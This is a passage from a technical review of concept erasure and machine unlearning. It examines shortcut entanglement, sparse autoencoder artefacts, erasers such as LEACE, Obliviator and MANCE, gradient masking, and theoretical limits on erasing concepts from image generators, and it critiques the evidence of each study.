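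A model may also leave some of its dimensions unused. When the same classifier had 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay reduced from 29 to 6 the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance. A large representation therefore doesn't guarantee that concepts are stored separately.

### Measuring the overlap as a model learns a shortcut

Singh (2026) tested whether a correlation in training data moves two directions together, in a student workshop paper titled *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether film reviews were positive. In a chosen share of the training reviews, a shortcut in the text also revealed the answer. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began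 with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2".

A third test used a shortcut that occurs naturally. The models had to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Sentences that do follow tend to reuse words from the first, and the training data exaggerated this tendency.

Training on the correlation greatly reduced accuracy, even on ordinary reviews that did not contain the capitalisation shortcut. When no training reviews contained the shortcut, Llama judged 93.2% of ordinary reviews correctly. When 99% of the training reviews contained it, Llama judged 49.0% correctly, about the same as guessing. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

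Singh also trained linear probes for the task and the shortcut at every layer and measured the overlap between the two probes' weight vectors. The table shows approximate overlaps in the deeper layers during the models' training, in which 99% of the data favoured the shortcut. The gap, in percentage points, is accuracy on test data where the shortcut works minus accuracy on data where it doesn't help.

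| Shortcut | Llama, overlap | Llama, gap | Gemma, overlap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.25–0.28 | 51 | 0.31–0.34 | 39 |
| Speaker label | 0.09–0.15 | 30 | 0.08–0.14 | 15 |
| Reused words | 0.10–0.15 | 15 | 0.06–0.11 | 14 |

Capitals produced both the largest overlap and the largest gap. Probes could recover the speaker labels almost perfectly, but the labels' direction stayed closer to perpendicular to the task. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when it aligns with the task, and that its presence in the representation isn't enough.

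The table only partly supports this. On Llama, speaker labels and reused words had similar overlaps, but the gap was twice as large for speaker labels. Singh also gives the angles only for training at 99%, so we can't tell how they changed as the correlation grew. The probes for film reviews were trained on at most 100 examples. By a rough estimate, two unrelated directions fitted to so few examples would overlap by almost 0.1 by chance, so the lower figures are hard to distinguish from noise.

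In a second experiment, with more training data, Singh added a penalty that discouraged the two directions from aligning. Llama's overlap for capitals fell from 0.28 to 0.07, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. The penalty also helped with reused words but made no real difference with speaker labels, where the overlap in this experiment was already below 0.01. This fits the idea that overlap causes the harm. But the improvement was exactly 10.0 points for both models on both shortcuts where the penalty helped. That is an odd coincidence, and I would want to see the experiment repeated before relying on the result.

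A more basic problem with angles is that the overlap between features depends on how we measure distance in the representation, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) emphasises. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the overlap falls to 0.07. This rescaling doesn't change the share of variance that a linear predictor can explain, whether we measure it before or after LEACE, so that share is a better measure than an angle of the damage that erasure must cause.

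### When the measuring tool creates the overlap

Singh knew which concepts to look for. When researchers don't, they often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each unit, or *latent*, stands for one concept, so researchers can erase that concept by removing the latent's direction. But if the latent mixes two concepts, removing its direction will damage both, even if the model itself stores them separately.

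In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that sparse autoencoders make this mistake when features are correlated and there are too few latents. In their simplest experiments, they trained an autoencoder with only one latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When the second could occur only alongside the first, the latent mixed in some of the second. When the two tended to avoid each other, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second.

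We can work out why for one of their cases. Suppose the first feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur together in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second feature whenever that feature occurs, so the average squared error is 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error on the first but captures part of the second, and the average error falls to 0.07. Training minimises this error, so it tends to produce the mixed latent.

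Projecting out this latent to erase the first feature would leave 29% of that feature's length and remove about 4% of the second feature's. The model would seem to have entangled the two features, although they are perpendicular. When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it recovered both correctly in Chanin and colleagues' tests with ordinary positive or negative correlation.

More latents can cause a different error, called *absorption*. A latent for American cities, for example, may fail to respond to New York and Detroit because those cities have latents of their own. Removing the general latent would then miss some of the cities. The two errors respond to size in opposite ways:

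| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | One latent mixes correlated features | A general latent misses specific cases |
| Relation needed between features | Any correlation | One implies the other |
| Part of training responsible | Penalty for inaccurate reconstruction | Penalty for using many latents |
| Worse when the autoencoder is | Too small | Large |

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a real model by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, adding 64 latents to each, and training them further. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should change accordingly. They compared this change with what random latents would produce. Hedging fell sharply as the autoencoders grew from 128 latents to 65,536, but it never reached zero. A language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents, so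 they expect some hedging in almost every autoencoder.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested such tools on text whose concepts were known in advance. They used grammar rules to generate 382,884 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. By selecting sentences, they could control how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They used this data to train probes and autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Because they left the models themselves unchanged, the experiment shows how correlations affect the tools, but not how a model comes to store concepts.

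The language models represented the four concepts separately. Each linear probe detected its own concept accurately and performed at chance on the others. The probes identified concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond that. They also identified concepts considerably better than the autoencoders, which usually spread a concept over ten or more latents.

Mueller and colleagues then changed one latent at a time and measured the effect near the model's output. They calculated each latent's selectivity by dividing its effect on the intended concept by its total effect on the values of all the other concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of autoencoder and two strengths of correlation in their training data. If each latent affected only one concept, the average would be very high.

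| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Changing one concept often changed several others, even when the autoencoder's training data had almost no correlation left between concepts, so correlation in that data can't be the main cause. Each latent seemed to act on its own part of the representation, because changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. So two directions can be separate in one layer and still affect the same concepts later in the model.

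This makes it risky to infer from a single layer that an edit will be harmless. But the experiment set each latent to five times its highest normal value, which may have pushed the model into states it never normally enters and caused some of the side effects.

### The same output with a different internal structure

The explanations so far involve a shortage of space, a correlation or a faulty measurement. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests another possibility, that ordinary training produces disorganised networks even when a tidy solution exists. The paper calls the result a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for example, changing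 a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues take their evidence from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had evolved some of these networks, including one that draws a skull, by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. The researchers trained a network with the same architecture but random starting weights to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard method.

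The two networks produced pictures that looked identical, so testing the outputs would never have revealed that the networks worked differently. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the skull shared most of their computation, and adjusting a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and adjusting any weight distorted the picture.

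Kumar, Clune and colleagues also found disorder when they examined the trained network in other coordinates and when they changed its weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. They ran these checks because the network might contain the same tidy features in different coordinates, which looking at individual neurons would hide. It is less clear whether any of this applies to large models. Their language-model example comes from GPT-3, an older model, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such failures can disappear in larger models. They argue that the internal disorder might remain, but the skull example shows only that this is possible.

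They also don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect, and later experiments support their caution. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that behaved almost like others in the same layer and then retrained the network. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and developed clearer, more symmetrical features. To score a network, they changed one weight at a time and counted how often the picture remained recognisable. Their method scored above zero on every picture, while three standard ways of removing weights always scored zero. But it worked well only at certain depths, which differed from picture to picture.

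Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular features than an ordinary one, with nearly the same output. With the same reward, a small language-model-style network learning modular division generalised to unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as one trained with weight decay alone. So gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce disordered features, at least in small networks.

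This structure matters for unlearning because unlearning trains a model on only part of its possible inputs. Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They built a network that computes the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single weight can control the slope on both sides. They then retrained it on positive numbers only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. Its performance on negative numbers changed little, while networks that had learned the function from examples deteriorated much faster.

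The advantage depended on the kind of change. The hand-built network needed the slope to move in small steps, and it did worse than the others when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't have the same symmetry. Similarly, Picbreeder networks preserved the rest of the skull when Lehman and Stanley retrained them to open its mouth, but not when the new picture had an arbitrary X on one side. Deleting knowledge might be more like adding the X than opening the mouth, so unlearning wouldn't necessarily be clean even in a tidy network.

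Lehman and Stanley also added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks before retraining them. In every test, the more neurons they added, the more the rest of the picture deteriorated. An extra dimension prevented all damage in the three-feature example, but that example assumes that the model used the dimension to separate its features when it first learned them. Lehman and Stanley added space to networks that were already well organised, and they suspect that retraining filled it with new features that did not use the existing structure.

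## Do stronger erasers or other encoders lower the cost?

Two comparisons can help separate method error from model entanglement without looking inside a model. The first uses two erasers on the same representations. If both hide gender equally well, but a classifier then recognises 60% of professions after one and 70% after the other, at least ten points of the first eraser's loss were method error. The second uses one eraser on representations of the same biographies from two *encoders*, the models that turn text or images into representations. If profession accuracy falls less with one encoder, the correlation between gender and profession can't explain the difference, because the biographies and labels are the same. The encoder with the larger loss probably entangles gender and profession more.

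Both comparisons require equal erasure, because an eraser that removes less usually damages less. LEACE looks cheap partly for this reason.

### What linear erasers leave behind

LEACE gives every group the same average representation, but groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose one number in a representation is always 0 for women and is 1 or −1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0, so a linear predictor can't use the number to predict gender, but its square is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

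Real representations contain many such traces. After He et al. applied LEACE to celebrity photographs, a linear attacker's AUROC for the erased attribute was only 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, depending on the encoder, while a small neural network's was 0.863 to 0.903.

One possible repair is to compute squares, products and other nonlinear features, then erase the concept linearly from those. Several older methods do this implicitly with *kernels*, functions that score how similar two inputs are. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only predictors that are linear in the new features. An attacker who applies another nonlinear function to those features may still recover the concept.

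### Obliviator: erasing in stages

Their own method, Obliviator, tries to remove all statistical dependence. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n inputs, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between representations i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the similarity between their concept labels, after shifting both tables so that every row and column averages zero. Then

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs.

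HSIC is large when inputs with similar representations tend to have the same label. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network to transform the representation. Training lowers the output's HSIC with the concept and raises its HSIC with the original representation and with the network's own input. If task labels are available, training also raises the HSIC with them.
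2. It looks for smooth functions of the network's output that are uncorrelated with the concept but strongly correlated with the information to preserve. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

The second step makes the task information easier to preserve in the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the repeated rounds, gender accuracy stopped falling before it reached chance. Working in rounds also lets them measure concept and task accuracy after each one, to see how much task accuracy falls as more of the concept is erased.

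Obliviator was tested on biographies, with gender as the concept and predicting which of 28 professions a person has as the task, and on two sets of tweets. For the tweets, the concept was the author's race, inferred from dialect. One task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the other was to tell whether a tweet mentions another user. On all three datasets, Obliviator brought the accuracy of predicting the concept close to the level reached by always guessing the more common label. The best earlier method remained 8 to 14 points above that level.

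On BERT's representations of the tweets about mentions, Obliviator lost little task accuracy with task labels and noticeably more without them. The representations were the same in both cases, so the extra loss came from the eraser's lack of information about what to preserve.

### A better eraser on the same representations

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* introduced another eraser in October 2026 and compared it with Obliviator on the biographies. The table gives approximate profession accuracy at about the same gender accuracy for both methods. Always guessing "male" would be right about 54% of the time. The two figures for Obliviator are for its versions with and without task labels.

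| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Professions, Obliviator | Professions, newer eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56% and 61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56% and 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 50% and 70% | 76% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 66% and 74% | 81% |

On BERT, the newer eraser kept 13 points more task accuracy than Obliviator, even though Obliviator used task labels and the newer eraser did not. If the probes found gender equally well after both methods, at least 13 points of Obliviator's loss came from the method itself. Unedited BERT representations gave 79.3% in the original LEACE experiment, so the newer eraser may have lost only about five points. However, the two experiments used different classifiers.

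The newer method trains an encoder to produce an erased representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation and the person's gender. Training penalises rebuilding errors and any HSIC between the erased representation and gender. If the erased representation were independent of gender and the decoder rebuilt the original perfectly, the representation would keep H(X|A), the most information any perfect eraser can keep. Obliviator instead preserves information by raising HSIC, which depends on the choice of kernel, so it may favour features the kernel is sensitive to over those that carry the most information.

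The advantage wasn't as large everywhere. On the tweets about mentions, the newer eraser only matched Obliviator with task labels.

A loss shared by all tested methods may only mean that nobody has found a better one. Before this comparison, Obliviator's 61% on BERT could easily have been mistaken for a limit, since Obliviator had beaten every rival in its own tests. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives its limit from a proof about every possible eraser, whereas Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

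### MANCE: keeping edits close to natural representations

Avitan and colleagues start from a different idea. They suppose that representations of real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that edits which leave this surface do unnecessary damage. Their method, MANCE, therefore tries to move each representation along the surface. The full version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. It then runs 60 rounds of the following steps:

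1. Using a small neural network trained to predict the concept, find the direction in which each representation would have to move to change the prediction fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface nearby.
3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along the surface, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
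4. Move the representation along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

MANCE++ retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing one trace of the concept can expose another.

Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. In 39 settings, they combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. The abilities to preserve were recognising professions, answer preferences and helpfulness, respectively. The other 80 used celebrity photographs. Each of 40 attributes was the concept to erase in two settings, once with its five most correlated attributes as the controls to preserve and once with its five least correlated.

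To compare erasers at equal damage, they limited how far control accuracy could fall and measured the concept leakage that remained. Leakage is the number of points by which a new probe beats always guessing the more common label. The table shows averages over the language-model settings where each method stayed within the limit.

| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | Settings within limit |
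|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 of 39 | 13.7 | 39 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 of 39 | 4.0 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 38 of 39 |

MANCE++ is clearly better at the 5-point limit. At the 1-point limit, its lead over Obliviator is less certain because its average omits six settings in which it did too much damage. Another table in the paper shows Obliviator within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings, which doesn't match the figures here. Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best round using the test data. That favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one, but it can hardly explain a difference of 18 points.

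The biggest improvement was on gender. With damage limited to 5 points, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none. Obliviator had erased gender from all four encoders tested in its original paper, so its failure here may be due to the damage limit or to the small training sets of 7,200 examples.

It is less certain that MANCE succeeds because it stays near the surface. A version without that constraint left 6 to 10 points of leakage, but it also replaced the individual distance limits with one fixed multiplier for every representation. The same multiplier can produce much longer moves in some directions than in others, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of direction.

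### Do more capable encoders make erasure cheaper?

Akbari and colleagues expected more capable language models to store gender and profession more separately. Obliviator's results were about the same on GPT-2 as on BERT, and better on LLaMA. On DeepSeek, with task labels, complete erasure reduced profession accuracy only slightly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world.

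The DeepSeek result shows that the biographies alone didn't make the larger loss on BERT unavoidable. It doesn't prove that BERT entangles the two more, because several things differed between the tests. BERT's representation was one summary vector of 768 numbers, while DeepSeek's was an average over all tokens and had 4,096. Akbari and colleagues also lowered the threshold for discarding directions on DeepSeek and LLaMA, so the eraser differed slightly.

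The later comparison suggests that an encoder's apparent advantage depends on the eraser. DeepSeek was worse than BERT with one version of Obliviator and better with the other. With the newer eraser, it was ahead by only about two points. LLaMA's 81% is higher still, but the erasure wasn't equal, since the probe could still identify gender 63% of the time.

The table shows how many points profession accuracy changed across the 13 language models when MANCE++ brought gender accuracy as close to chance as it could within the 5-point limit.

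| Model family | Change in profession accuracy, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: −2.8; 1.5B: −3.0; 3B: −2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: −3.4; 3B: −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: −1.7; 9B: +0.3; 27B: −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: +1.3; 4B: +1.7; 12B: −1.0; 27B: −1.1 |
| Mistral | 7B: −2.8 |

Larger models don't consistently do better. The 3B Llama lost less than the 1B model, but the largest Gemma 2 model lost more than the smaller ones. Each test used 2,400 biographies, so random error of about a point could explain many of the differences.

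The choice of image encoder also made little difference to LEACE's loss on celebrity photographs. He and colleagues could largely predict that loss from the correlation and the classifier's original accuracy. Correlation is therefore a more likely explanation for the loss than entanglement specific to one encoder.

Changing the correlation while keeping the encoder fixed can have a much larger effect. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets using DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emoji. They varied the percentage of happy tweets written in African-American English and set the percentage for sad tweets to 100 minus that number. The table compares sentiment accuracy before erasure with accuracy after erasure had reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying race to 55%.

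| Share among happy tweets | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The base-rate limit alone doesn't require so large a loss. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, an 80% share means a base-rate gap of 0.6. With race accuracy at 55%, the rates of "happy" predictions can differ by at most 0.1 between the groups. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 0.5, which still allows accuracy of up to 75%. But DeepMoji didn't reach 75% even before erasure, so we can't tell how much of the drop a better eraser could have avoided.

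### When the controls are correlated with the target

Avitan and colleagues found that, with the same encoder, MANCE++ could remove "male" from photographs completely or hardly at all, depending on which attributes it had to preserve. With the five controls least correlated with "male", such as narrow eyes and blurriness, it reduced leakage to chance level within the 1-point limit. With the five most correlated, including lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, it left 37.3 points of leakage even at the 5-point limit, the same as LEACE.

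A rough calculation suggests that no eraser could have met this limit. The correlation between being male and wearing lipstick is about 0.8 in strength. The real proportions differ somewhat, but if half of the people were men and half of all the people wore lipstick, the base-rate gap would also be 0.8. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, complete erasure would then make at least 40% of judgements about lipstick wrong. If those judgements were more than 85% accurate beforehand, their accuracy would fall by more than 25 points, which alone would lower the average over five controls by more than 5 points.

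The choice of controls also affects the general results. MANCE++ could erase 39 of the 40 attributes within the 1-point limit when tested with the least correlated controls, but only 19 with the most correlated. Good results on unrelated controls are therefore weak evidence that erasure spares related abilities.

### When a probe fails to find the concept

A probe may miss a concept that is still there because its training went badly. Akbari and colleagues found that neural-network probes identified gender no better than chance on representations where another type of classifier was right about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the other classifier. They therefore used three neural networks and seven classifiers of the other type in their main tests, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten.

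Avitan and colleagues tested for remaining gender information with a single small neural network, which can miss information that is still there. On Gemma 3 12B, the network identified gender 53.9% of the time after LEACE, which is exactly chance. After they removed further directions from the same representations, its accuracy rose to 60.6%. Removing directions can't add information about gender, so the network must have missed some after LEACE. It could also have missed some in cases where MANCE++ reached chance. A stronger probe might then show that MANCE++ did little damage partly because its erasure was incomplete.

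## Does entanglement inside the model cause the damage?

Neither comparing BERT with DeepSeek nor studying a single model can isolate the effect of entanglement. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that when a language model forgets some examples, its performance drops most on the retained examples whose representations are closest to the forgotten ones. But examples with similar representations usually have similar meanings too, so the damage may come mostly from shared content rather than from how the model stores it.

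In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues tried to separate model entanglement from real-world correlation by training several models on the same text so that each stored it differently.

### Confining a subject to part of a network

Wybitul and colleagues used *selective gradient masking*, which Shilov and colleagues had used to confine biology to a small part of a network. Wybitul and colleagues' language models have 16 blocks, each with 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 4,096 hidden units, which process it further. They reserved one head and 64 hidden units in every block for biology.

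In ordinary training, an algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and amount of change that would improve the model's prediction. Masking changes this procedure according to the article:

- For a biology article, the model predicts with all its weights, but the algorithm sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero. Only the reserved part learns from the article.
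- For a random tenth of the other articles, the model predicts with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to do without it.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

An earlier method, gradient routing, blocked the gradients of activations rather than those of weights. According to Shilov and colleagues, this also distorts the gradients of the weights that should keep learning and lets some of the unwanted knowledge into the rest of the network.

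Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also learns from unlabelled examples of its concept. Shilov and colleagues call this *absorption*. When they trained a model on English and Spanish stories, the unlabelled Spanish stories still mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish.

They then deleted the reserved part. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they wanted models that had biology knowledge but differed in how separate it was from knowledge of other subjects.

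### Six models trained on the same text

The experiment used six models with 254 million parameters each, all trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The share of training steps that used masking was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, depending on the model. Ordinary training came first and masked training afterwards. Spreading the masked steps throughout training would have separated biology strongly even at a low share, because of absorption.

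To check that the models differed, the researchers turned each test passage into a vector by averaging its last-layer activations. They compared the biology vectors with those for other subjects using three measures. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each subject with the distance between subjects. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the two groups' averages on many nonlinear features. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto random lines and measures how far one group would have to move to match the other.

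Biology moved away from the other subjects on all three measures as the share of masking rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other. The adjacent topics (medicine, chemistry and earth science) also drifted away from the remaining articles, though only a quarter to a third as far as biology did, even though masking had treated both sets of articles alike. The researchers suspect that absorption moved the adjacent topics, because they contain unlabelled biology.

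Next, they applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes the model worse at predicting biology articles while training it on the others. It concentrates on the words that the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains the model on the other articles while pushing all its weights away from their original values.
- RMU is the method that Li and colleagues used to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr.

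The researchers tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting, and found the smallest loss on other subjects at each level of forgetting. The table compares the less entangled models with the one trained without masking at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. This rise means that the model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability on a typical biology passage.

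| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

Under WGA, about three quarters of the ordinary model's loss on unrelated subjects was therefore avoidable without changing the text or the unlearning method. The WGA results also split the models into the same two groups as the entanglement measures.

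The other results are less clear. The error ranges for WDR overlapped. WDR may benefit less from separation because it disturbs all the weights, wherever the model stores biology. RMU did very little damage to any model, so its fourfold difference is between very small numbers. The model with 20% masking was one of the more entangled models, but it did about as well under RMU as the less entangled group.

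Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking also localises biology in a few weights, so an unlearning method might do less harm because it has fewer weights to change, even if the representations are no easier to separate. They also trained only one model at each level of masking. The error ranges come from repeating the unlearning, not the training, so they don't include chance differences between the models.

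Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that the model itself contributes to the damage, because neither the data nor the algorithm can explain these differences.

### A lower bound for image generators

*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, also from September 2026, starts with the model as it is and tries to calculate how much damage its entanglement makes unavoidable. It studies image generators, which use a prompt to guide them as they turn random noise into a picture over many steps.

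It records a generator's activations at one layer, halfway through generating a picture, and averages them over the picture to get one vector per prompt. A concept's *activation region* is the set of points within a small radius of any vector from a prompt whose picture contains the concept. The *entanglement coefficient*, κ, is the share of the target concept's region that overlaps with other concepts' regions, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

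Let ε be the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited generator still draws the target. Let γ be an upper limit on the average distance by which the edit moves the vectors of other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

L comes from the first of two stated assumptions, that the generator is smooth. If an edit or a change of prompt moves a vector, the probability of drawing the concept can change by at most L times the distance moved. The second assumption is that thoroughly erasing a concept moves every vector in its region by at least some minimum distance.

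The proof starts with prompts in the horse region, which produce a horse with probability 1 before the edit and at most ε after it. By smoothness, the edit must have moved their vectors by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the shared part of the region also move at least that far. If these make up a share κ of all prompts for other concepts, then prompts for other concepts move by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average.

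For "horse" in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the paper estimates κ at 0.81. It finds that an L of 0.174 is large enough for every pair of prompts tested. If the edited generator may still draw horses 5% of the time, the vectors of other concepts must move by an average of at least 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.174, or about 4.4 units. Six erasure methods moved the horse vectors themselves by about 6 to 16 units.

### What the proof leaves open

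The proof needs a third assumption, stated only in the paper's appendix, that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the shared region. But κ is a share of the horse region, not of the other concepts' prompts. Of the paper's 65 concepts, seven count as neighbours of "horse", and the paper finds negligible overlap between "horse" and the rest. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the shared region, they would make up only 7/64, or 11%, of the prompts for other concepts, far less than the required 81%. The bound is more plausible if it covers only the neighbours.

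The proof also assumes that an edit can't treat close vectors differently, because it extends the minimum movement from the horse vectors to every vector close to them. In a space with many dimensions, however, vectors can be close by the paper's standard and still be easy to tell apart. For example, two concepts' vectors might form round clouds in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres 5 units apart. If we draw 50 vectors from each, well over 90% of one concept's vectors will be as close to some vector of the other concept as two vectors of the same concept typically are, so the paper's method would estimate κ to be near 1. But the best linear classifier could tell the concepts apart 99.4% of the time, so an edit might separate them too.

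Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem limits the movement of vectors, not the damage to pictures. Smoothness means that a small movement can't change the picture much, but a donkey's vector could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether a different generator would have a smaller κ. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a similarly restricted condition for when a single unlearning step can't achieve the required forgetting without making the current model worse on retained data. The more forgetting the step has to achieve, the harder it is to avoid that damage.

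### Thirteen methods compared

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* also tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with five target concepts: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. An image classifier labelled every picture with one of the 65 concepts. The erasure score is the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as something other than the target when the prompt named the target. The neighbour score is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of the target's neighbours, as a percentage of its accuracy on the original generator's pictures. The table shows the average scores of eight methods.

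| Method | Erasure score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours. Some that spared the neighbours also erased less than their erasure scores suggest. When prompts only hinted at the target, for example by describing a jockey at a racetrack, the SEOT generator still produced it 24.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% before erasure.

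But a strong eraser didn't have to do as much damage as STEREO did. With indirect prompts, the target appeared in 3.5% of STEREO's pictures and 0.5% of SLD's. SLD erased about as thoroughly by both measures and scored 41 points higher on neighbours, so at least 41 points of STEREO's damage came from method error.

STEREO's neighbour score fell steadily as κ rose, from 32.0 for castle (κ = 0.27) to 1.8 for dog (κ = 0.89). The paper also reports that STEREO moved the neighbours' vectors by a distance nearly proportional to κ. The ratio of distance to κ varied by only 7.8% across the five targets, which the paper presents as support for the theorem.

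However, the theorem requires the movement and κ to be measured at the same layer, and the paper measured them at different layers. Its estimates of κ at the layer where it measured the movement are quite different from the ones it used, for example 0.36 for cat and 0.39 for castle. With those values, the ratio varies more than threefold, so the exact proportionality no longer holds, although the neighbours still moved least for castle.

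The paper later tested four methods on five more targets. The average neighbour score fell from 65.0 for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for car (κ = 0.83), so a large difference in κ went with a fairly small difference in damage.

### Should a generator without dogs still draw labradors?

The results for dog and castle seem to show how much harder an entangled concept is to erase.

| Method | Dog, erasure | Dog, neighbours | Castle, erasure | Castle, neighbours |
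|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75.0 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| EDiff | 62.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| SalUn | 90.0 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.0 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 83.1 |
| SEOT | 68.0 | 84.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
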